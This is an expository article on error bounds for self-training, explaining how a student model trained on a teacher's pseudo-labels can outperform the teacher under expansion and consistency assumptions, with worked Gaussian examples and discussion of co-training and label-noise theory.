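# How self-training error bounds depend on the teacher that supplies the pseudo-labels

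## Teachers, students and the quantities in the bounds

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which one model learns from labels that another model predicted. It suits problems where examples are plentiful but correct labels are expensive. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) dates the word "pseudolabel" to 2013 but traces the practice to 1965.

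Suppose a researcher has fifty thousand photographs of animals, each labeled with the correct species, and a much larger set of unlabeled drawings. She trains a classifier on the photographs and runs it on the drawings. Its prediction for each drawing is a pseudo-label, and the classifier that makes these predictions is the teacher. She then trains a second classifier, the student, to reproduce the pseudo-labels. No one supplies the correct labels for the drawings, so the student also learns from the teacher's mistakes. Still, in practice the student is often more accurate than the teacher. Error bounds for self-training are theorems that give an upper limit on the student's error rate, and many of them include the teacher's error rate as a term.

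Photographs and drawings come from different distributions, meaning that they differ systematically and not just by chance. Learning with labels from one distribution (the source domain) and only unlabelled examples from another (the target domain) is called unsupervised domain adaptation. In semi-supervised learning, the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, for example a thousand photographs with labels and a million without. The survey *Self-Training* by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) covers the semi-supervised setting. A few labelled photographs held back from training give a fair estimate of the teacher's error rate on other photographs, but a good score on them guarantees very little about its error rate on drawings.

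In the basic algorithm that Amini and colleagues describe, the classifier labels only the examples on which it is confident, a new classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until no examples remain to label. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a student that learns from labelled source images and from confident teacher labels on target images, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The theory is easiest to follow in a simpler scheme, where a fixed teacher labels every target example once. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) analyses this scheme. Its analysis covers both settings because it uses labelled data only through the teacher. Most of the definitions below come from that paper, in slightly simpler notation.

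### Error, disagreement, consistency and expansion

Let P be the target distribution, so that P[…] stands for the share of target examples with some property. For an example x, let y(x) be its true class, T(x) the teacher's label and S(x) the student's. The teacher error is the share of target examples that the teacher labels wrongly:

Err(T) = P[T(x) ≠ y(x)]

The student's error, Err(S), has the same form with S in place of T. The disagreement between the two models is the share of examples on which their labels differ:

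Disagreement = P[S(x) ≠ T(x)]

The researcher can estimate the disagreement between student and teacher from unlabelled drawings alone, but she can't estimate the teacher's error or the student's that way. If the student changes 5% of the teacher's labels, the disagreement is 5% whether those changes correct mistakes or introduce them.

The remaining quantities depend on which changes to an example should not change its class. A drawing of a horse still shows a horse after a small crop or a slight change in shading. Let B(x) be the set of permitted variants of x, which are all points within distance r of A(x) for some allowed data augmentation A, such as a crop or a flip.

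B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − A(x)‖ ≤ r for some allowed A}

Two examples are neighbours if they have a permitted variant in common, so the neighbourhood of x is

N(x) = {x′ : B(x) and B(x′) overlap}

and the neighbourhood N(V) of a set V collects the neighbours of all its members. With no augmentation, B(x) is a ball of radius r and the neighbours of x lie within 2r. The reason for defining neighbours by overlap is that labels then carry across: if a classifier gives one label throughout B(x) and one label throughout B(x′), and the two sets share a point, both examples must have the same label.

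The consistency loss of a classifier is the share of examples whose predicted label changes under some permitted transformation:

R(S) = P[S(x′) ≠ S(x) for some x′ in B(x)]

An example counts if even one variant in B(x) flips the prediction, so this worst-case measure is stricter than an average over random augmentations. It doesn't need true labels either. However, a software search of B(x) can miss such a variant, so a measured value may be too low.

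Applying the same formula to the true labelling gives the separation condition, R(y) ≤ μ. The separation error μ is small when few examples are close enough to a class boundary for a permitted change to move them across it. If permitted changes could turn many drawings of donkeys into drawings of horses, μ would be large, and even a perfectly accurate student would have a large consistency loss.

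Expansion concerns the shape of each class. Let Pᵢ be the distribution of examples in class i. The distribution satisfies (a, c)-expansion if, for every class i and every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a,

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}

In words, if a set holds at most a fraction a of a class, its neighbourhood is at least c times as large or covers the whole class. If c is 3 and V holds 10% of the cat drawings, then N(V) holds at least 30% of them. This is demanding because it must be true of every such set. Suppose woodcuts make up 10% of the cat drawings and no woodcut has a neighbour in any other style. If V is all the woodcuts, its neighbourhood within the class is V itself, so the factor is 1 and expansion fails for any a of 0.1 or more. If a is 0.05, the condition no longer covers that set, but sets of woodcuts that hold at most 5% of the class must still expand into other woodcuts.

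A teacher's mistakes form such a set. If the set expands enough, many neighbours of the wrongly labelled examples lie outside it and have correct labels. A student trained to predict consistently across neighbours can then learn the correct labels instead of the teacher's wrong ones, which is the idea behind the main theorem of Wei and colleagues. Other papers measure expansion differently, for instance between the examples a teacher labelled and those it did not, so values of c from different papers are not comparable.

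### Two Gaussian classes

These quantities can be computed for a simple example in which the target examples are split equally between two classes. Each class is an isotropic Gaussian in d dimensions, with variance 1/d in every direction. The standard deviation along any line is therefore 1/√d, while a typical point lies at a distance of about 1 from its class centre. The example uses no data augmentation. Wei and colleagues set r = 1/(2√d), which is half a standard deviation, so neighbours lie within one standard deviation of each other.

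To establish expansion one has to find the set V that grows least, out of every set of a given size. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality solves this problem. Among all sets with the same probability under a Gaussian, it states, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) gains the least when one adds all points within a fixed distance. It is therefore enough to check half-spaces, and that is a calculation along a single line. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A half-space holding a share p of the class ends at Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre. Adding every point within one standard deviation shifts the cut by one, so the neighbourhood holds a share

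Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1)

For p = 0.5, the cut passes through the centre and the enlarged set holds Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 of the class, so the set grows by a factor of 1.68. Smaller half-spaces grow by larger factors, so 1.68 is the smallest factor for any set of up to half the class. Wei and colleagues state a slightly weaker result, (0.5, 1.5)-expansion.

Tripling the radius replaces the 1 in the formula by 3. A set that holds half the class can at most double, however large the radius, because nothing holds more than the whole class. A factor of 6 is possible only for sets below a sixth of the class, which is why the second pair of values has a smaller a. At p = 0.16 the neighbourhood holds 0.978 of the class and the factor is 6.1, hence (0.16, 6)-expansion. The formula gives these values for three sizes of set:

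| Share of the class in V | Neighbourhood, base radius | Factor | Neighbourhood, triple radius | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 0.999 | 2.0 |
| 0.16 | 0.50 | 3.1 | 0.978 | 6.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 5.2 | 0.91 | 18 |

The theorem on fitting a teacher's labels requires a factor above 3. For sets of 16%, the base radius gives a factor barely above 3, and the triple radius gives one well above it. If a teacher mislabels at most 16% of each class, its mistakes form a set small enough for the factor of 6 to apply.

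The larger radius has a cost in separation, since wider permitted changes carry more examples across the boundary. For the running example, assume μ = 0.001 at the triple radius. This value is chosen for illustration and comes from no data. By the same one-dimensional arithmetic, it corresponds to class centres about 9.2 standard deviations apart. With the centres in the same places, the base radius would give a separation error of about 0.00002, so tripling the radius roughly doubles the factor for sets of 16% and multiplies μ by nearly fifty. (Two Gaussians always overlap slightly. Wei and colleagues deal with this by assigning each point to its likelier class, which changes the results very little when the centres are well apart.)

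Real images don't follow Gaussian distributions, but the calculation extends to some other distributions. Wei and colleagues show that (0.5, 1.5)-expansion also holds when each class is a Gaussian transformed by a map that stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor κ, provided the radius is also multiplied by κ. Such a map can bend a class into a complicated curved surface.

### Why the training set does not expand

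Expansion is a property of the whole distribution, and it fails on almost any finite sample from it. In the Gaussian example with d = 10,000, one standard deviation is 0.01, so even at the triple radius neighbours lie within 0.03 of each other. Two random points from the same class are about 1.41 apart. In a training set of any realistic size, no example has a neighbour, so the neighbourhood of a set of training examples adds no others and the expansion factor is 1. Grouping the training points by distance would not work either, because the two class centres are only 0.092 apart, about a fifteenth of the typical distance between two members of one class.

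The student nevertheless trains on a sample. Because it is a parametric model, such as a neural network, it cannot behave arbitrarily between the training points. If it fits the pseudo-labels and is consistent on the sample by a wide enough margin, standard generalisation bounds imply that it is also consistent on most of the distribution, where expansion does hold. Wei and colleagues show that when a network can separate the true classes with a large margin, the number of unlabelled examples needed for this grows only polynomially with the dimension. In earlier analyses of nonparametric methods, the number needed grows exponentially.

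Expansion is hard to check on natural images because nobody has access to every possible photograph. Wei and colleagues instead used BigGAN, an image generator whose entire range of outputs they could search. They trained a classifier on generated images in ten broad classes such as dog, car and fruit. It reached 93.74% accuracy on validation images, so its mistakes make up about 6.3% of the distribution. For 200 images from each class, they searched the generator's outputs for a similar image that the classifier got wrong. They found one within a set distance for 20% of the images, so the set of mistakes has a neighbourhood about three times its own size. For the examples they display, the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away than those found by the search.

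This is decent evidence that populations of images expand where samples do not, but it falls well short of confirming the assumption, because the experiment tested only one of the small sets that the definition covers. The factor also depends on the cut-off distance. Wei and colleagues judged by eye that images within that distance looked alike, and did not estimate μ.

### Three meanings of "weak"

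Much of the literature describes teachers as weak, and the word has at least three meanings. The oldest comes from boosting, a method that combines many poor classifiers into a good one by weighted vote, training each new classifier with extra emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Here a weak learner is an algorithm that is guaranteed to do slightly better than chance, for example with an error of at most 45% on a two-class problem, for every distribution over correctly labeled examples. Kearns and Valiant asked whether such an algorithm can always be turned into an accurate one, and Schapire proved in 1990 that it can. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024) and *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) still call this conversion "weak-to-strong learning". The resemblance to self-training is mostly in the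 terminology, because boosting uses correct labels throughout and a student has none on its target.

Frei and colleagues call a teacher weak if its error is below a fixed constant that depends neither on the dimension nor on how accurate the final student must be. They prove that, for two symmetric classes of a certain kind, repeated self-training from such a teacher gets arbitrarily close to the best possible classifier. For Gaussian classes, their formula gives a constant of at most about 0.0016, or fewer than two mistakes in a thousand, which is a much lower error than the word "weak" suggests. The constant is probably smaller than it needs to be, so worse teachers may well suffice, but the theorem does not cover them.

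In the third meaning, a teacher is weak relative to its student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tune a small pretrained language model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and fine-tune a much larger model on those labels. The setup is an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The small model is weak because the large one would do better if trained on the same correct labels. This meaning doesn't require a particular error rate.

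A small model that supervises a larger one and mislabels 20% of a two-class target is therefore weak in the sense of Burns and colleagues, but far too inaccurate for the theorem of Frei and colleagues to apply. Boosting theory does not apply either, because a weak learner has to produce a new classifier each time the weights on the examples change, and this teacher is a single fixed model.

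## Why the teacher's error appears in the bound

The simplest bound on the student's error follows from the definitions alone. When the student mislabels an example, either it disagrees with the teacher there, or it agrees with the teacher and the teacher is wrong. Adding the probabilities of these two cases gives the triangle inequality:

Err(S) ≤ Disagreement + Err(T)

Suppose a teacher mislabels 16% of the drawings and the student changes 5% of the teacher's labels. The student's error is then at most 21%. It is also at least 11%, since the student can't correct more labels than it changes. With two classes, every changed label either corrects a mistake or spoils a correct label, so the exact figure is

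Err(S) = Err(T) + share spoiled − share corrected

The triangle inequality allows for the case where every teacher label the student changes was correct. To prove that the student is more accurate than its teacher in a two-class problem, one has to show that more than half of its changes are corrections.

Training usually minimises the disagreement between student and teacher. If the student can copy the teacher exactly, the disagreement reaches zero and Err(S) = Err(T). According to Amini and colleagues, this is why self-training algorithms label only part of the data in each round, since labelling everything at once would produce a new classifier that performs exactly like the old one.

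*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes a student that copies its teacher's mistakes. The teacher is a sentiment rule that labels a document "positive" if it contains "incredible", "negative" if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that assigns one weight to each word can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then matches every pseudo-label, repeats every mistake, and is useless on documents that contain neither word. But a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence representation improves on the same rule, so the outcome depends on the student as well as the labels.

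### Two truths behind the same labels

Without assumptions about the data, no student, however capable, is guaranteed to do better than the teacher. The proof compares two possible true labellings that would produce the same training data.

Let the teacher's error be e, with e at most 1/2. Choose two sets of examples, A and B, that don't overlap and each have probability e. Let y_A be a labelling that differs from the teacher's exactly on A, and y_B one that differs from it exactly on B. If y_A is the truth, the teacher's error is e, and the same is true if y_B is the truth. The two labellings differ from each other on all of A and all of B, which together have probability 2e. Wherever they differ, the student's label can match at most one of them, so

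Err_A(S) + Err_B(S) ≥ 2e

where Err_A and Err_B are the student's errors under the two truths. At least one of these errors must therefore be e or more. The student can't adapt to the true case, because the unlabelled examples and the pseudo-labels are identical in both. If the training procedure is random, the inequality applies to the average errors instead.

Suppose a teacher labels 100 drawings and gets 16 wrong. The mistakes might be drawings 1 to 16 or drawings 17 to 32. A student that relabels drawings 1 to 16 makes no mistakes in the first case and 32 in the second. A student that relabels half of each group makes 16 mistakes in either case, as does one that copies the teacher. Copying is therefore an optimal strategy in the worst case.

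Any guarantee below e needs an assumption that rules out at least one truth in every such pair. Wei and colleagues improve on the triangle inequality by ruling out truths that often change class between close neighbours. Amini and colleagues cite a related result that, in semi-supervised learning, access to the distribution of unlabelled examples doesn't improve sample-size guarantees without very strong assumptions about how labels depend on examples.

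The theory of learning from corrupted data contains an argument much like the two-truths argument. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study an adversary who replaces a fixed share of the training examples with anything it likes. They prove an upper limit on the share that any learner can tolerate, using the "method of induced distributions", in which the adversary's errors make different truths generate the same data. A learner can reach an error of 5% only if the adversary's share is below 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. The general form of this limit, in *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, holds however large the sample is. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially a lower bound on the learner's error in several models of this kind.

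### Random mistakes and systematic mistakes

These limits concern the worst case, and much higher error rates can be harmless when the mistakes are random. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed two-class labels that each have the same probability η of being wrong, independently of the example and of each other. A student disagrees with such a label in two situations: the student is wrong and the label is right, or the student is right and the label is wrong. Hence

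Disagreement = Err(S) · (1 − η) + (1 − Err(S)) · η = η + (1 − 2η) · Err(S)

If 30% of the labels are flipped, a student S disagrees with a fraction 0.3 + 0.4 · Err(S) of them. A perfect student disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a student with 10% error disagrees with 34%. Choosing the student with the least disagreement therefore recovers the truth, as long as the truth is among the candidates. The triangle inequality is very loose here, since it gives an error bound of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for the perfect student.

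With noisy labels, the student needs more data because it has to detect a smaller difference between good and bad candidates. Suppose it chooses from a million candidate rules and must achieve an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. About 370 labels suffice if all are correct, while Angluin and Laird's argument shows that about 96,000 suffice if 30% are flipped. As the fraction of flipped labels, η, approaches one half, the number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

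Now suppose the teacher is a fixed classifier that is wrong on 30% of inputs and always gives the same answer to the same input. If the student can represent that classifier, the student that disagrees least with the pseudo-labels is a copy of the teacher. The table compares three candidate students under both kinds of label.

| Candidate student | Error | Disagreement, random flips | Disagreement, fixed teacher |
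|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Repeats a third of the fixed teacher's mistakes | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Copy of the fixed teacher | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The labels in both columns have a 30% error rate, but the order of the candidates is reversed. So the error rate alone can't determine how well a student will do.

In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) let the probability of a wrong label, η(x), vary from one input to another. Each input the student gets wrong then adds 1 − 2η(x), weighted by how common the input is, to the student's expected disagreement with the labels it is given. If η(x) is below one half everywhere, every mistake increases the disagreement, so the true labels still have the lowest disagreement. A fixed teacher violates this condition wherever it errs, because η(x) is 1 there. Each such input adds −1 before weighting,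 so the student reduces its disagreement by making the same mistake as the teacher.

Even when η(x) stays below one half, their result requires a student that can represent the true labels. In their counterexample, the true boundary is curved and the students are straight lines. The best line misclassifies two of sixteen points. When three other points have a noise rate of 0.4, a line that misclassifies four points has a lower expected disagreement than the best line does, so training selects it. Noise concentrated in particular places can therefore cause errors in a student that is too simple, as systematic mistakes can in a student flexible enough to copy them.

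Lang and colleagues object to treating a model's pseudo-labels as noisy labels, since the teacher is either right or wrong on each input and no random process corrupts the labels. That is correct, but deterministic mistakes can still look random when the student lacks the features that caused them. Suppose the teacher classifies web pages by the links that point to them, and the student is given only the text on the page. If the text is unrelated to whether the links are misleading, the student cannot learn to copy the teacher's mistakes.

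### Co-training with two independent views

Blum and Mitchell (1998) built a method on this idea in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. Each example has two parts, or views, such as the words on a web page and the words in the links that lead to it. They assume that either view alone is enough to determine the class. They also assume conditional independence, meaning that among pages of the same class, the words on the page carry no information about the words in the links.

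A teacher that uses only the links then makes mistakes that are independent of the page text, given the true label. Let α be the share of positive examples that it labels negative, and β the share of negative examples that it labels positive. For a student that sees only the page text, the pseudo-labels are equivalent to true labels flipped at random at these two rates. Blum and Mitchell prove that the student can learn from them whenever α + β < 1, if its class of rules is learnable under ordinary random noise. The condition α + β < 1 holds exactly when the teacher labels a larger share of positive examples than of negative examples as positive.

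The proof makes the two rates equal by adding more noise. Suppose a teacher that identifies course home pages misses 60% of them (α = 0.6) and wrongly flags 20% of other pages (β = 0.2). Changing two sevenths of its negative labels, chosen at random, to positive lowers the share of course pages with a wrong label to 0.6 × 5/7 ≈ 0.43 and raises the share of other pages with a wrong label to 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 ≈ 0.43. The identity for random flips now applies, so the disagreement is about 0.43 + 0.14 · Err(S), which is smallest for the true labelling.

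On the web pages that Blum and Mitchell used, 22% of which were course home pages, this teacher's error would be about 29%, which is worse than the 22% from answering "no" to every page. Yet under conditional independence, a student trained on its labels can become as accurate as desired. The teacher's error rates affect how much unlabelled data the student needs, but they don't limit how low its final error can go.

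The result therefore depends on the independence assumption, which Blum and Mitchell doubt is plausible. They point out that if it holds, only four labellings are consistent across the two views: the correct one, its reverse, all positive and all negative. The unlabelled data then almost determine the classes. A slightly useful teacher is enough to pick out the correct labelling, but few real datasets are likely to have this much structure.

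Their experiment gave encouraging results on 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments. They started with 12 labelled pages and trained one classifier on page text and another on link text. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the one page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not, and these joined the training set. Error rates on held-out pages, averaged over five random splits, were:

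| Classifier | 12 labelled pages only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link text | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

The experiment tests the theorem only indirectly. The theorem applies to a student trained once on all of the teacher's labels, while the experiment added a few confident labels at a time, and nobody measured how independent the two views were. The experiment also used only one dataset and one classification task.

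In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester later proved an error bound that supports the related practice of training the two classifiers to agree on unlabelled examples.

### Expansion in place of independence

Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. They consider the positive examples only, and let each classifier either answer "positive" with confidence or give no answer. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets on which the two classifiers are confident. The distribution is ε-expanding if, for all such sets,

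P[exactly one is confident] ≥ ε · min{P[both are confident], P[neither is confident]}

When exactly one classifier is confident on an example, it can label that example for the other. The condition guarantees a supply of these examples until the confident sets cover nearly all the positive class. It is also nearly necessary, because if the classifiers reach a pair of confident sets with no such examples, neither can give the other new labels.

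Balcan and colleagues give an example with clusters. Suppose the positive pages form many clusters in each view. Under independence, a page from one cluster of link texts could belong to any cluster of page texts, so confidence in a single cluster would spread across the whole class in one round. Suppose instead that each cluster is linked to only three in the other view. Independence now fails badly, but confidence can still spread from cluster to cluster if the pattern of links is well connected. It just takes several rounds. Their theorem puts the number of rounds at the order of

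(1/ε) · log(1/final error) + 1/(ε · initial coverage)

where the initial coverage is the share of examples on which at least one classifier is confident at the start. Independence therefore justifies training a student once, while expansion explains why practical co-training repeats the process.

In exchange, the theorem assumes that a classifier is never confident and wrong. Some simple learners meet this requirement. If the positive class is a rectangle, for example, the smallest rectangle around the known positives never includes a negative. The pseudo-labels are then all correct, and the teacher's only defect is that it leaves some examples unlabelled. The teacher's error is absent from the final bound because the assumptions set it to zero on everything the teacher labels. (Lang and colleagues later proved a weak-supervision theorem that allows wrong labels and contains Blum and Mitchell's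 result as a special case.)

Balcan and colleagues also simulated what happens without this assumption. They created 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view, linked each cluster to three in the other view, and let a link cross to the opposite class with probability 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. Starting from some positive clusters, the confident region spread rapidly through the positive class and, after a delay, through the negative class at a similar rate. In all three simulations, overall accuracy rose and then fell. By their approximate analysis, accuracy peaks when the share of positives covered equals the share of negatives not yet covered. Expansion spreads wrong labels as readily as correct ones, so when labels are imperfect, something else must limit the errors.

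### Source error and target error

In domain adaptation, it also matters which examples the teacher's error is measured on. The researcher from the earlier example trains her teacher on photographs, where fur texture and grassy backgrounds may be excellent clues to the species, but line drawings have neither. Training doesn't penalise the teacher for mistakes on drawings, so it might mislabel 3% of photographs and 40% of drawings.

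The bound contains the teacher's error on drawings because every probability in the triangle inequality is taken over the distribution on which the student must perform. The teacher's error on drawings is 40%, so a student that changes 5% of the teacher's labels there has an error between 35% and 45%. Using the teacher's 3% source error instead would give a limit of 8%, far below the student's actual error.

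A low source error limits the target error if the two domains overlap enough. For example, if no set of images were more than five times as common in the target as in the source, a source error of 3% would mean a target error of at most 15%. But photographs and drawings hardly overlap, so no such factor exists for them. Wei and colleagues note that other theories of domain adaptation assume a limit on some measure of the discrepancy between the domains. Their own analysis keeps the teacher's target error in the bound instead of comparing the domains.

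The two-truths argument also holds with any number of labelled photographs, because the two truths can agree on every photograph and differ only on drawings. Labelled drawings, however, would help. If the teacher's error is 16%, the sets A and B together hold 32% of the drawings, so ten labelled drawings have a 98% chance of including at least one from these sets, which would show which of the two truths is correct. Many other truths would remain possible, because the teacher's mistakes could lie almost anywhere among the unlabelled drawings. With fifty labelled drawings, the researcher could estimate the teacher's error on drawings to within about ten percentage points and use that to estimate the bound, but she still wouldn't know which of the remaining pseudo-labels were wrong.

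## Fitting the teacher while penalising inconsistency

A wrong pseudo-label is easier to correct when most of the neighbouring examples have correct ones. Suppose the teacher calls one drawing of a horse a donkey and labels the similar drawings around it correctly. A student that gives neighbours the same label can't agree with the teacher on all of these drawings, and it disagrees least if it changes the one wrong label. Wei and colleagues build this conflict into a training objective that penalises both disagreement with the teacher and inconsistency:

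L(S) = (c + 1)/(c − 1) · Disagreement + 2c/(c − 1) · R(S) − Err(T)

Here c is an expansion factor. If c is 6, the weight on disagreement is 1.4 and the weight on the consistency loss is 2.4. The last term depends only on the teacher's error, so it does not change which student minimises the objective, and training can ignore it. Its purpose is to make L(S) an upper bound on the student's error.

### The premises and the theorem

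Let ā be the largest share of any class that the teacher mislabels. Wei and colleagues assume that ā is below 1/3 and that the target distribution satisfies (ā, c̄)-expansion for some c̄ above 3. The c in the objective is c̄, capped at 1/ā because a neighbourhood can't be larger than the whole class. If the teacher mislabelled a third of some class, c would be at most 3. Since ā refers to the worst class, a teacher with an overall error of 5% can still exceed the 1/3 limit by mislabelling half of a rare class.

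The two Gaussian classes from the first section can meet these conditions. One example has class centres 9.2 standard deviations apart and a linear teacher whose boundary passes midway between them but is tilted by about 77 degrees from the correct one. The teacher mislabels 16% of each class, and its mistakes within each class form a half-space, the shape that expands least. At the triple radius they expand by a factor of 6.1. Since c = 6 is below both this factor and 1/0.16 = 6.25, it is a valid choice.

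Under these conditions, Wei and colleagues prove a lemma that applies to every classifier S, however it was trained:

Err(S) ≤ L(S)

To get from the lemma to the theorem, one inserts the true labelling y into the objective. It disagrees with the teacher on a share Err(T) of the examples, and its consistency loss is at most μ. Hence

L(y) ≤ (c + 1)/(c − 1) · Err(T) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ − Err(T) = 2/(c − 1) · Err(T) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

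A student Ŝ that minimises the objective has a value no higher than L(y), so by the lemma

Err(Ŝ) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · Err(T) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

For the running example, with a teacher error of 0.16, c = 6 and μ = 0.001, the bound is 0.4 × 0.16 + 2.4 × 0.001 = 0.0664. The student mislabels at most 6.64% of the target examples, compared with the teacher's 16%.

The objective takes these values for three possible students in the same example:

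| Student | Error | Disagreement | Consistency loss | L(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true labelling | 0 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.066 |
| A copy of the teacher | 0.16 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| One label for every example | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.54 |

Copying the teacher, which was an optimal strategy in the worst case without assumptions, now has the highest value of the three. The teacher's tilted boundary runs through the dense part of both classes, and 69% of the examples are close enough to it that a permitted change can flip their labels. The disagreement penalty rules out the student that is perfectly consistent because it ignores its input.

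The lemma gives R(T) ≥ (c − 1)/c · Err(T) when applied to the teacher. If the premises hold with c = 6, any teacher with 16% error must therefore have a consistency loss of at least 13%. The researcher can measure this loss on unlabelled drawings, but can't tell from them whether a low value means that the teacher is accurate or that the premises fail.

The theorem takes the minimum over all classifiers, including the true labelling. A real network may not be able to represent the true labelling, and training may not find the minimum. The lemma still applies, with whatever value of L(S) the network reaches.

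### How a shared mistake spreads

The proof is shortest when the classes are perfectly separated (μ = 0) and the student is perfectly consistent (R(S) = 0). The true labelling is then consistent too, and it disagrees with the teacher on exactly a fraction Err(T) of the examples. So a consistent student that minimises disagreement with the teacher disagrees on at most that fraction.

Let M be the set of the teacher's mistakes, and V the part of M on which the student is wrong as well. By expansion, the neighbours of V within the same classes have a probability of at least c · P(V). At most Err(T) of this can lie in M, so the correctly labelled neighbours make up at least

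c · P(V) − Err(T)

Each of these neighbours shares a permitted variant with some example in V. Because the student gives one label to all variants of an example, it gives the neighbour the same wrong label. If it calls a certain horse a donkey, it also calls the neighbouring horses donkeys. The teacher labels those neighbours correctly, so student and teacher disagree on every one of them. They also disagree on every teacher mistake that the student corrects, which adds Err(T) − P(V). Altogether,

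Disagreement ≥ [c · P(V) − Err(T)] + [Err(T) − P(V)] = (c − 1) · P(V)

Since the disagreement is at most Err(T), the shared mistakes satisfy P(V) ≤ Err(T)/(c − 1).

Suppose the student in the running example repeated the teacher's mistakes on 4% of all examples. These mistakes and their neighbours would make up at least 24% of examples. At most 16% could be teacher mistakes, so the student would be wrong on at least 8% where the teacher is right. It would also disagree with the teacher on the 12% it corrected. In total, it would disagree with the teacher on at least 20%, but the true labels disagree with the teacher on only 16%. The limit on shared mistakes is 0.16/5, or 3.2%.

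The student can also be wrong where the teacher is right. Each such error is a disagreement, and so is each correction:

P(new mistakes) + Err(T) − P(V) ≤ Disagreement ≤ Err(T)

The new mistakes therefore can't exceed the shared ones. Each kind is at most Err(T)/(c − 1), so their sum is at most 2/(c − 1) · Err(T), which is the theorem's first term. In the running example that is 3.2% + 3.2% = 6.4%, and the separation error accounts for the other 0.24 percentage points of the bound.

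### When the bound is below the teacher's error

The bound improves on the teacher when

2/(c − 1) · Err(T) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ < Err(T)

Multiplying by c − 1 and collecting terms gives 2cμ < (c − 3) · Err(T). This is possible only if c is above 3, and then the teacher's error must satisfy

Err(T) > 2cμ/(c − 3)

The threshold of 3 comes from the two kinds of mistake in the proof. At c = 3, the student could correct half of the teacher's mistakes and make an equal number of new ones. The table shows how the terms change with c:

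| c | Weight on teacher error | Weight on μ | Largest worst-class error allowed | Break-even teacher error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 33% | none |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 25% | 8μ |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 17% | 4μ |
| 11 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 9% | 2.75μ |
| 21 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 5% | 2.33μ |

In the running example, the break-even point is a teacher error of 0.4%. If the teacher's error is lower than this, the bound is higher than the teacher's own error. The student may still be better than the teacher, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Above the break-even point, one can repeat the procedure with the student as the new teacher.

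A worse teacher raises the bound in two ways, because its worst-class error also limits c. If the teacher mislabels the same share e of every class, c is at most 1/e, and the first term of the bound is at least

2e²/(1 − e)

This is about 26% for e = 0.3, 6.1% for e = 0.16 and 0.5% for e = 0.05. So even with perfect separation and the best possible expansion, the theorem guarantees little improvement for a teacher that is wrong on 30% of each class.

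Allowing larger transformations has a similarly limited benefit. At the base radius, sets of 16% expand by a factor of only about 3.1, and the bound is about 15%, barely below the teacher's 16%. Tripling the radius lowers the bound to 6.64% but multiplies μ by nearly fifty. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger neighbourhoods help to explain why aggressive data augmentation works well in practice. In this example, however, widening the radius further would gain almost nothing, because the expansion factor is already 6.1 out of a possible 6.25, and μ would keep increasing.

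Wei and colleagues also give a bound for learning without a teacher, in which μ is the only error term. They attribute the extra teacher term here to weaker requirements. The theorem with a teacher needs expansion only for sets as large as the teacher's mistakes in a class, instead of for sets of up to half a class, and its lemma covers students with any consistency loss. They remark that a student trained on pseudo-labels could have a guarantee similar to the teacher-free one if the stronger expansion condition held and the student's consistency loss were low.

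### A subpopulation that the teacher gets entirely wrong

The woodcuts from the first section show what happens when the premises fail. Suppose cats make up 20% of all drawings and 10% of the cats are woodcuts, so woodcuts of cats make up 2% of the target. No woodcut has a neighbour in any other style, and the teacher labels every woodcut of a cat as a fox.

The woodcuts are among the teacher's mistakes, so ā is at least 0.1 and the expansion condition applies to them. But their expansion factor is 1, and the theorem requires a factor greater than 3. Choosing a smaller ā is not an option, because the teacher's mistakes determine its value.

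If the researcher trains with the weights for c = 6 anyway, the student will keep all of these mistakes. A student that calls every woodcut cat a fox is perfectly consistent on them and agrees with the teacher. Correcting them would leave it equally consistent but make it disagree with the teacher on 2% of the target, which would raise the objective by 1.4 × 0.02 = 0.028.

By the two-truths argument, no other method could do better from the same data. Labelling the woodcuts as cats and labelling them as foxes are both consistent across neighbours, so both remain possible under the new assumptions.

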